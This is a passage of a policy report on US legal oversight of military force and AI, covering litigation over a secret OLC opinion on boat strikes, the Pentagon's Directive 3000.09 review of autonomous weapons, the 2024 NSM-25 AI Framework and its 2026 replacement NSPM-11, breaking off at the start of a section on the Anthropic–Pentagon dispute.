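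A judge advocate also could not easily have reopened the larger question of whether the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. Military officials had been told in August that it was. Once OLC had endorsed that view, agency lawyers had to treat it as settled, and Executive Order 14215 reinforced that duty. Hegseth's dismissals may have made judge advocates more cautious about objecting, though no public evidence ties the dismissals directly to the advice on the boats. OLC's opinion limited what the lawyers could usefully object to, regardless of who led them.

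### The opinion in court

The administration let members of Congress and their staffs read OLC's opinion in mid-November 2025. One senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. Former federal ethics officials asked the Justice Department to investigate how its lawyers came to write it. Legislators also put a provision in a draft defence bill that would cut Hegseth's travel budget if he did not hand over the unedited video of the strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for 'immediate' release of legal opinion*.

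The public still cannot read the opinion. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for its release in December 2025. A federal court in New York heard arguments in June 2026, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026). The U.S. government (2026) told the court in July that legal advice was "only one of many inputs" into a decision on military action.

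Engelmayer rejected much of the government's case on 30 September 2026. Agencies may normally withhold legal advice, but not the rules they apply, which courts call "working law". He found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes. Officials had repeatedly cited the opinion to defend the strikes as lawful, which made it harder to describe the opinion as mere advice.

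The remaining obstacle was a separate privilege that protects communications that inform a president's decisions. The government can lose this privilege by circulating a document beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes. Engelmayer ordered the government to give him, privately if it wished, the name of everyone who had seen the opinion. The Pentagon's general counsel had sworn only that access was limited to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order, but he refused on 27 October, calling its arguments "baseless". The government filed another declaration and a further brief on 10 November, and had not released the opinion by 18 November.

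This privilege gives the government a reason to keep an opinion among a few senior officials. Sharing it with many military lawyers might uncover mistakes, but may also let the public obtain it. The NSA's lawyers could not read the opinions on Stellar Wind, and the errors in them went uncorrected for years.

Other lawsuits concern the strikes themselves. Relatives of two Trinidadians killed in one strike have sued, and so have Ecuadorian fishermen who survived another. The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) reports that the attack injured at least two of the crew. These cases could require a judge to decide whether an armed conflict exists, unless the government wins dismissal on grounds like those that ended the Awlaki family's suits.

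## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

Pentagon lawyers also review the legality of every new weapon the military intends to buy, often years before anyone proposes an operation that would use it. Since 2012, a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09 has also required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. This senior review is the only established American procedure written for machines that can choose what to attack.

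### The legal review of every new weapon

In the ordinary legal review, lawyers determine whether the law of war forbids the weapon itself, whatever the circumstances of a particular attack. Treaties ban some weapons outright, such as lasers designed to blind. Others are unlawful because they would by their nature cause needless suffering, or because nobody could aim them at a military target, as with a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

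The office of each service's top judge advocate normally carries out the legal review. The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the same review for weapons with autonomous functions. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law and review modified weapons as well as new ones.

A treaty requires most countries to conduct similar reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon has reviewed weapons since 1974 under its own policy, which a defense secretary can change. Ratification would make the review harder to abandon but would not add an outside reviewer. Article 36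 leaves each country to judge its own weapons and does not require it to publish the results.

Autonomy makes a weapon harder for lawyers to review. A lawyer can judge a bullet largely from its design, but whether an autonomous drone can tell a tank from a bus depends on its software, where the military uses it and what the enemy does to fool it. The same drone might find tanks reliably in an empty desert and fail in a crowded town. The senior review is meant to deal with such problems before the weapon reaches a commander.

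### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but only a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A drone sent after that formation is semi-autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if sent to hunt for any tank of a certain model.

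Autonomous weapons generally need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding (being made available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to the second. If a later version's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved, the process starts again.

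The directive's exemptions from senior approval are wide. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, including "fire and forget" missiles that home in on a chosen target. They also cover weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as a person supervises them and they aim at equipment rather than people. One example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way are also exempt, as are devices that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

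Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed drones, cyber tools and anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement at that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

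Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use, and a change of software or settings may be enough to move some weapons from one category to the other. The directive therefore requires senior review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. It also forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways its exemption does not cover unless they have approval. But the service developing a weapon submits it for review, so that service makes the initial judgement about whether review is needed. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice but does not have to. President Obama's cyber directive likewise let the proposing agency judge the risk.

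### What the officials must verify

Before development, the three officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. The design must leave the people who command and operate the weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when it uses force. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area they intended, it must stop or request further instructions. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that it limits the chance and consequences of failure. If the weapon uses AI, the developers need plans for complying with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary legal review.

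Before the military fields a weapon, the officials need evidence that the plans worked. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to interfere with it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators must have suitable training and controls they can understand, including a clear way to switch functions off. Once the weapon is in service, someone must monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. The final legal review must also be complete before fielding.

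These checks are demanding and require the technical evidence that lawyers reviewing a drone strike or a cyber operation often have to take on trust. But the standard for human judgement is loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A person need not control the weapon manually or approve each shot, and it may be enough for a commander to decide when, where and why to use it.

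The Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't require a person to select each target, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human intervention. Pentagon statements have blurred this point. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", a phrase people usually take to mean that a person selects each target.

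The Pentagon's general counsel gives guidance on significant legal issues and coordinates on the legal review of each weapon submitted for approval. The general counsel and the chairman's legal adviser also have representatives on the working group that supports the three officials. None of these lawyers has a vote on approval, although under another provision the services may support only weapons consistent with the law. The directive gives lawyers from the State and Justice Departments no part in the review, which is therefore closer to the Pentagon's internal review of cyber operations than to the interagency lawyers' group.

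Any of the approving officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The ordinary legal review and testing should still apply, because other parts of the directive require them, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that they were done.

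### No publicly known reviews

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon adopted the directive, a spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Congressional Research Service reached a similar finding that year. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

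One explanation is that the services did not want weapons that choose their own targets, or did not trust the technology. The review may also have discouraged the services from pursuing such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the process as "incredibly rigorous", and a programme manager with a deadline has good reason to avoid it by having an operator choose the targets. In that case, the directive would have kept people in control without anyone having to reject a weapon.

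The trigger for review may also be too narrow. The United States has used automatic missile defences for decades, and the exemptions cover most of them. A developer can also avoid the review by describing a weapon as semi-autonomous, even if its software does most of the searching for targets. Breaking Defense raised the possibility that some weapons met the test but received waivers. Unclear procedure may have been another obstacle. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that the old text did not explain how to start a review. The 2023 version names the office that receives requests.

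The 2019 statement fits all of these explanations, and it is too old to show much about current practice. The best evidence would be the Pentagon's records of exemptions from senior review, which it has not published. The 2023 directive calls for this documentation before development and again before fielding whenever a weapon with autonomous functions is exempt. Many nearly autonomous weapons in those records would suggest that the criteria for senior review are narrow, while only a few would suggest that the services had held back from developing them.

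### What Congress can find out

No statute requires the senior review, but three successive defence authorisation acts make the Pentagon report on it to the defence committees. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023).

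In Section 1066 of the 2025 act, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the U.S. Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received waivers, those under review and those that failed. The first report was due on 31 December 2025 and had to cover earlier years too, so the committees should have been able to learn from it whether the 2019 statement was still true. No public account of the report seems to have appeared. The next is due by 31 December 2026.

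Section 1061 of the 2026 act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, separately requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The section also expanded the yearly lists to include weapons that are undergoing a legal review, have failed one or have had one waived, so legislators evidently thought the legal review itself could be waived.

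These rules make it harder to hide a waiver from Congress, though both the notices and the yearly reports may have classified annexes. A larger gap is that the Pentagon does not have to list the weapons it exempted, so a report with four empty lists could mean either that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon or that every proposed weapon was exempt. The committees also learn the outcome of a legal review but have no right under these sections to read the reasoning. A notice can arrive 30 days after a waiver, when the weapon may already be in use, whereas the Pentagon has 48 hours to give notice of a sensitive cyber operation.

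Sections 1066 and 1061 also apply to any successor directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid them by renumbering the policy. It could still shorten the lists by widening the exemptions. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed in June 2026 (Coons and Reed, 2026), would put requirements for the review of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into statute, so a defense secretary could not remove them by revising a directive.

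### The revision ordered for September 2026

President Trump's AI memorandum (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. A search of the web and news reports on 6 December 2026 found no revised text and no report that the Pentagon had issued one, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. If it did issue one, it would have had to brief the defense committees within 30 days, but it could have done so in private.

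The memorandum left the content of the revision largely open. It called for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, in line with a wider policy that favours rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could cite that policy to justify a stricter or a looser review, but Hegseth's public remarks point towards a looser one. In a January speech he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

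Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the update in June. He asked, among other things, what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the Pentagon would stop enemies from manipulating weapons into hitting the wrong people (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but reliability does not stop a weapon from destroying the wrong building if someone has put that building on the target list.

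### Software that recommends targets

Frontier AI is now more likely to help draw up target lists than to control weapons. The Congressional Research Service report *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. But the military used AI systems extensively to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. NOTUS cited reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

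Early in that war the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility. The label was reportedly out of date. It is unclear whether a model helped choose the school, but a model that relied on the same data could have repeated the error.

Suppose an officer asks a general-purpose model to read thousands of intelligence reports and suggest twenty buildings to bomb. The officer picks ten, and aircraft destroy them with ordinary guided bombs. The model may have more influence over who dies than any software in the bombs, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover it because it is not a weapon system. The bombs do not need senior approval either, since a person selected the targets. A judge advocate may review the strikes, but nobody has to verify the model's error rate or the officer's training in using it before the military uses it.

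A weapon with the model built into it would not necessarily need senior review. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds, identifies and ranks the possible targets, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. That definition sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the operator to check the evidence. The general rule about "appropriate" human judgement still applies, but no senior official has to confirm that the weapon meets it.

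The timing of the review also suits general-purpose models poorly. Officials approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, for a stated mission and set of targets. A company develops a general-purpose model for many customers, finishes most of the work before the military buys it and may then update it every few months. An officer can use the same model for logistics and targeting on the same day. A substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon requires a new review, but the directive has no equivalent rule for a planning tool.

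Weaker guidance covers some of this software. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identified targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, NPR reported. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage. But the three senior officials must verify monitoring, among other things, before approving an autonomous weapon. For the other projects, the principles come from a memo that the audit's director said was not a binding instruction. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

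Some analysts want to widen the definition of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed classifying software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. Tan (2026) favoured a more limited update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A wider definition would cover software built for targeting, but a general-purpose model would still be hard to classify because it becomes part of a weapon only when someone asks it about targets.

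A rule based on use would avoid that difficulty, and the House Armed Services Committee included one in its version of the 2027 defence bill. The provision would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including planning and target development. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (U.S. Senate, 2026) takes a similar approach, listing intelligence support for lethal targeting among the "high-consequence" uses of AI.

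Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planning software needs its own rules. Planning normally involves many people with different expertise, who can catch one another's mistakes. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but people can rarely trace how it reached its answer. In the same article, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported congressional oversight but worried that restrictions would stay in place after the technology had improved.

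A broad rule could also become unworkable. It could cover even weather forecasts, which materially influence air strikes, and three senior officials could not review hundreds of projects twice each. The House text calls for guidelines rather than senior approval of every system. This is a sensible start if the guidelines identify which uses need a fuller review.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported. This version defines that phrase no more closely than the directive does. It would also bar the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Both committees sent their bills to the full chambers on 15 June 2026. On 3 December Congress was still considering what to include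 in the final act, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). It is not clear whether either provision on planning will survive.

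## The 2024 AI memorandum and its 2026 replacement

From October 2024 until June 2026, the executive branch had a rule based on how agencies used AI. President Biden set it out in NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), dated 24 October 2024. The memorandum pushed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered them to manage the risks. Most of the detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (AI Framework), which the Deputies Committee had to approve.

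The Framework applied to AI in "national security systems", a legal term for computer systems that are used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons, or that handle classified information. Other government AI came under civilian rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The White House published the Framework as soon as it took effect, whereas the drone rules became public only after lawsuits.

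### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The Framework banned agencies from using AI for nine purposes. A few bans were firm. AI could not make the final decision on someone's immigration status or infer a person's religion or politics solely from biometric data such as a face scan. Agencies also had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

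Other bans added little to existing law. Agencies could not use AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech or "unlawfully" disadvantage people because of their race, sex or religion, both of which were already illegal. The ban on detecting people's emotions had an exception for any "lawful and justified reason". Some bans only set conditions. An agency could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, for example, if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

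The category below banned uses was high-impact uses, in which an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to safety, civil liberties or national security. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were high-impact, including using biometrics to track people in real time for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and deploying malicious software that let AI rewrite code without human oversight. A separate category, with extra safeguards, covered decisions about federal employees, such as hiring and dismissal.

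Weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09. That directive does not cover a general-purpose model that suggests buildings to bomb, but such a model would probably have counted as high-impact under the Framework. Before using the model, the military would have had to test it and train its users. An agency could still have avoided these steps by arguing that its officers relied mainly on other evidence, so the model's output was not a "principal basis" for the decision.

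### Testing and waivers

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess the system's purpose, its likely benefits, the ways it might fail and the quality of its data. The assessment was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the agency could not see a commercial model's training data, it had to get a description of the data from the supplier. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

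The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, reviewers who had not been directly involved in developing it also had to evaluate it. The agency had to train operators on the system's limits, guard against their relying too heavily on its answers, and keep monitoring it once it was in use. Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices, until 22 April 2025, three months into President Trump's second term.

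Each agency's chief AI officer ran most of this system. The officer chaired a governance board of senior officials, or chose someone else to chair it, and kept a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The officer also had to check that the agency complied with the Framework. But the same person was supposed to promote AI inside the agency and remove barriers to its use. The Framework also listed the chief AI officer among those who could carry out the independent evaluation.

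Chief AI officers could also waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. They first had to consult privacy officers or other relevant officials, then explain in writing why following the practice would increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, do exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They had to report each waiver to the agency's leaders immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

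This waiver procedure was stricter than the one in Directive 3000.09, which lets the deputy defense secretary waive senior review indefinitely. Chief AI officers had to decide on each waiver personally, record it centrally, and review it every year. They could not waive the nine bans. The procedure's weakness was that the official in charge of speeding up adoption also decided when a safeguard had become an unacceptable impediment.

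Privacy and civil liberties officials provided another check. The officials overseeing AI reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy, and their suggested duties included investigating complaints and reports of misuse. They had to report on their work at least once a year, publicly as far as secrecy allowed.

### The lawyers' role

Lawyers had a smaller part in this process than in reviews of drone strikes or cyber operations. Every governance board had to include a senior legal official, alongside officials responsible for budgets, data, procurement and other matters. Agencies also had to decide who would assess legal risks. But the minimum practices did not include a legal review, and a chief AI officer could grant a waiver without consulting a lawyer.

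NSM-25 mostly called for settling legal questions in advance, for whole categories of AI use. Section 4.1(g) required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their legal, policy and privacy rules, consulting the Justice Department "as appropriate". The reviews had to cover inaccurate outputs, possible conflicts with international law, and how to handle models trained on Americans' personal information. The Justice Department also had to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies acquire and use AI. NSM-25 set no deadline for either task.

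### The lawyers' directive on Americans' data

Lawyers from across the executive branch had already jointly addressed one of these questions in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models* (2024), which credits "interagency lawyers" as its authors. Joshua Geltzer, then the NSC's legal adviser, oversaw their discussions, as Savage reported in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans’ private data*. The White House held back the four-page, unclassified document when Biden signed NSM-25 and released it in November 2024 after the New York Times asked about it.

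The lawyers' main problem was that companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, including some personal information about Americans. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work since 1981, lets agencies collect, keep or share such information only under procedures the attorney general has approved. If buying a model counted as collecting its training data, those procedures could limit how long an agency kept the model and who could use it. Geltzer told Savage that the lawyers worried these limits would severely inhibit experiments.

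The lawyers concluded that acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data. It might count if the agency could recover the original data and had the authority and intent to do so. But if a model's answer to a prompt contains information that the agency does not already hold, the agency should presume that it has collected that information once an officer saves or uses it. If an agency retrains a model on intelligence it has gathered about Americans, the usual rules on searching, keeping and sharing that intelligence apply.

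Under the guidance, general counsels were supposed to consult the Justice Department's national security chief and the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence about significant new legal interpretations. Agencies were also supposed to coordinate with both offices before retraining a model on information from FISA surveillance. The guidance was much weaker on record-keeping. It asked agencies to consider "what documentation, if any" they should keep of prompts meant to return information about Americans, so an agency could decide to keep none, which would leave inspectors with little to check.

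Few other public rules cover this subject. According to Just Security, Congress has not addressed the use of AI in surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, which targets foreigners abroad but also picks up Americans' communications. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. If the surveillance court has analysed the issue, its analysis is still classified.

Because the White House published the guidance, outsiders could test its reasoning. In the law journal comment *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) accepts the lawyers' conclusion about buying models but argues that their rules for retrained models cannot work. An agency can find and delete a record in a database, but training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can reliably remove one document's influence without retraining. The Pentagon's procedures generally let it keep unevaluated information about Americans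 for no more than five years, so a single expired document could force it to discard a whole model. Feldman expects cautious agencies to avoid retraining and to buy commercial models they cannot inspect.

The point about deletion is sound, but whether agencies will react this way is less certain. The guidance applies the rules on searching, keeping and sharing data only "where applicable", which gives agency lawyers some room to adapt them, though Feldman doubts they will use it. Feldman's example of a retrained model, Scale AI's Defense Llama, was trained on military doctrine and the law of war, which would not normally trigger the rules on Americans' data. Models also sometimes repeat their training data, so the lawyers had good reason to be careful about retraining. Feldman acknowledges this risk and proposes lighter rules for models that can be shown not to reveal personal information.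 That seems a reasonable compromise if someone outside the agency checks the evidence.

The lawyers regarded their answers as provisional and promised to review them every six months. The Trump administration inherited that task. At least two reviews had come due by the time Feldman wrote, but no revision had become public.

### Gaps in outside review

Lawyers from several agencies wrote the guidance together, but no such group had to review individual uses of AI. Each agency decided whether a planned use was high-impact, assessed the risks, ran the tests and approved the result. A council of chief AI officers worked to harmonise the agencies' policies, and the national security adviser received the inventories and waiver notices, but the Framework did not require anyone outside an agency to agree before the agency used a system.

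If the CIA wanted a model to classify people as suspected terrorists, the Framework did not require the agency to show the proposal to any lawyer from the State or Justice Departments. Under the 2013 drone guidance, by contrast, lawyers and officials from other departments considered every nomination. Deeks proposed an interagency process to fill this gap.

The system gave Congress no formal role either. NSM-25 required yearly progress reports to the president for at least five years, but neither it nor the Framework created a new report to Congress. Legislators might still have learned of some waivers, because privacy officers had to include them in reports under a 2007 statute that go to congressional committees and agency heads. No provision gave the committees the inventories or the risk assessments. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers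 each year, but not the reasons for them.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump revoked the executive order behind NSM-25 on his first day back in office, but left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months. During that time, intelligence agencies' own rules relied on it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed three days before Biden left office, made the Framework's restrictions and safeguards the minimum for all intelligence agencies. Under Trump, officials amended the directive to reflect orders ending diversity programmes, but kept its references to NSM-25.

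NSPM-11 ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the AI Framework. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the lawyers' guidance on Americans' data. The lawyers had tied their six-monthly reviews to NSM-25, but they were interpreting Executive Order 12333 and the attorney general's procedures, which NSPM-11 did not change. If the guidance was rescinded, agencies must still follow those procedures but no longer have an agreed view of how they apply to AI.

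Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 orders the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department to start exchanging data and AI models. The 2024 guidance did not authorise agencies to share models trained on intelligence they had collected, and required a separate legal and policy review of any proposal to do so.

Section 2(d) replaces the Framework's nine bans with three general ones. National security agencies may not build or use AI for censorship, give it an ideological slant, or use it for unlawful or unauthorised surveillance. The section also makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for protecting privacy and civil liberties "at every level of command". NSM-25 had also called for a responsible human chain of command, but the Framework set out what officials had to do before using a risky system, while section 2(d) mainly establishes who is answerable if something goes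 wrong. This may have little effect in practice, since nobody was punished for the 2021 Kabul drone strike even though the chain of command was clear.

NSPM-11 has no category for high-impact uses and no list of safeguards for them. Its only waivers concern suppliers. Section 3(b), a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may waive this requirement for up to a year and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

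NSPM-11 also gives lawyers no stated role. The attorney general is on the list of recipients, but none of the tasks mentions the Justice Department, general counsels or legal review. Agencies must still obey the law, and their lawyers can still advise them, but the memorandum does not require anyone to ask for that advice.

### The documents still to come

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. Section 3(c) called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, by 3 September 2026. OMB's director had to issue it jointly with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that oversees the security of those systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump re-established the committee in a separate memorandum in June 2026. Section 3(d) set the same deadline for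 a classified annex.

Two more documents were due by 3 October. Section 5(e) required a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for all national security agencies. Section 5(f) required standard methods for testing AI systems. White House officials were to review both before publication.

It is unclear which of these documents now exist. The annex would not be public in any case, and the strategy and test methods could have gone to the White House without being published. The rescission took effect immediately, so agencies had no White House minimum for testing high-impact systems, and they may still have none. Under section 3(e), agencies must update their own rules after the new guidance comes out, which implies that the old rules apply until then. But the intelligence agencies' directive is hard to apply in the meantime, because it takes its minimum safeguards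 from the Framework that the president rescinded.

The governance policy could restore much of what the agencies lost. Section 3(c) says it should be as consistent as possible, "to the extent appropriate", with civilian rules such as those OMB issued in April 2025. DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025) describes those rules as risk-based and requiring impact assessments. The rules also kept a high-impact category. According to Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025), this category includes AI used in immigration and asylum decisions, for which agencies must test systems before deployment, provide human review and offer a chance to appeal. The Trump administration had therefore already accepted such safeguards for civilian agencies, but how many of them will apply to military and intelligence agencies depends on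 what OMB and the committee consider appropriate.

The table compares the two sets of rules, leaving aside anything issued later under NSPM-11.

| | NSM-25 and the AI Framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine listed purposes, some of them allowed under conditions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risk tiers | Prohibited and high-impact uses, with a separate category for decisions about federal staff | None, though the governance policy could add them |
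| Waivers | Chief AI officer could set aside a safeguard for up to a year, renewable; national security adviser told within three days | Agency head may keep a barred supplier for up to a year; two White House advisers told within 30 days |
| Legal review | Agencies reviewed their legal rules, consulting the Justice Department as appropriate; a legal official sat on each board; no required review of each use | None specified |
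| Reporting | Yearly inventories to the national security adviser and progress reports to the president | Mostly left to the governance policy |
| Public disclosure | Framework published; yearly count of waivers; agency guidance public where feasible | Memorandum published; annex classified; risk strategy and test methods to be reviewed before any publication |

### Continuity or the removal of safeguards

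Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He argued this in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. He pointed out that both presidents wanted people in the chain of command to answer for how the military uses AI, an idea with support in both parties. But he questioned whether anyone would trust the Trump White House to carry out such a policy.

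The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 weakened protections because it told agencies to respect civil liberties without explaining how, while the Framework had given them concrete steps to follow. EPIC also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since the law protects many noncitizens too. That wording cannot remove anyone's constitutional or statutory rights, and Executive Order 12333 still covers permanent residents. At most, the wording might make officials less careful with noncitizens' data.

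Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. That description is broadly right about the emphasis, although Biden had also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly.

Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought NSPM-11 required both speed and safeguards. Nguyen's account overstates how much the testing of frontier models changed, by saying that Biden had left it to a civilian standards body and companies' voluntary cooperation and that Trump brought it inside the national security agencies. Biden's NSM-25 did give the civilian body the job of voluntary safety testing, but it explicitly left agencies to evaluate the systems they wanted to use for national security. NSPM-11 adds a common set of test methods, which could be an improvement because an agency that designs its own tests can make them easy to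 pass.

Horowitz is right that the two presidents' stated aims overlap. But EPIC's reading better describes the rules agencies must follow, at least until the governance policy appears. NSPM-11 immediately removed the high-impact category, the required tests and the record of waivers, but only promised a replacement. EPIC wrote four days after Trump signed the memorandum. A policy modelled on OMB's civilian rules would address much of EPIC's criticism.

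Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and funding for independent evaluation. A president could not then rescind them by memorandum, as Trump did with NSM-25.

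## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the meaning of lawful use

NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance but lets the executive branch decide which surveillance is unlawful. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tried to keep a firmer contractual limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed it. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" and, when Anthropic refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk.

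If a contract permits every lawful use, its limits depend on how government lawyers interpret the law. Under Executive Order 14215, the attorney general's interpretation binds everyone in the executive branch. A new secret legal opinion, like those behind Stellar Wind, could therefore expand what the Pentagon does under such a contract without any change to its text. A court could interpret "lawful" for itself in a contract dispute, but the supplier would first have to find out what the government was doing.

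### The negotiations

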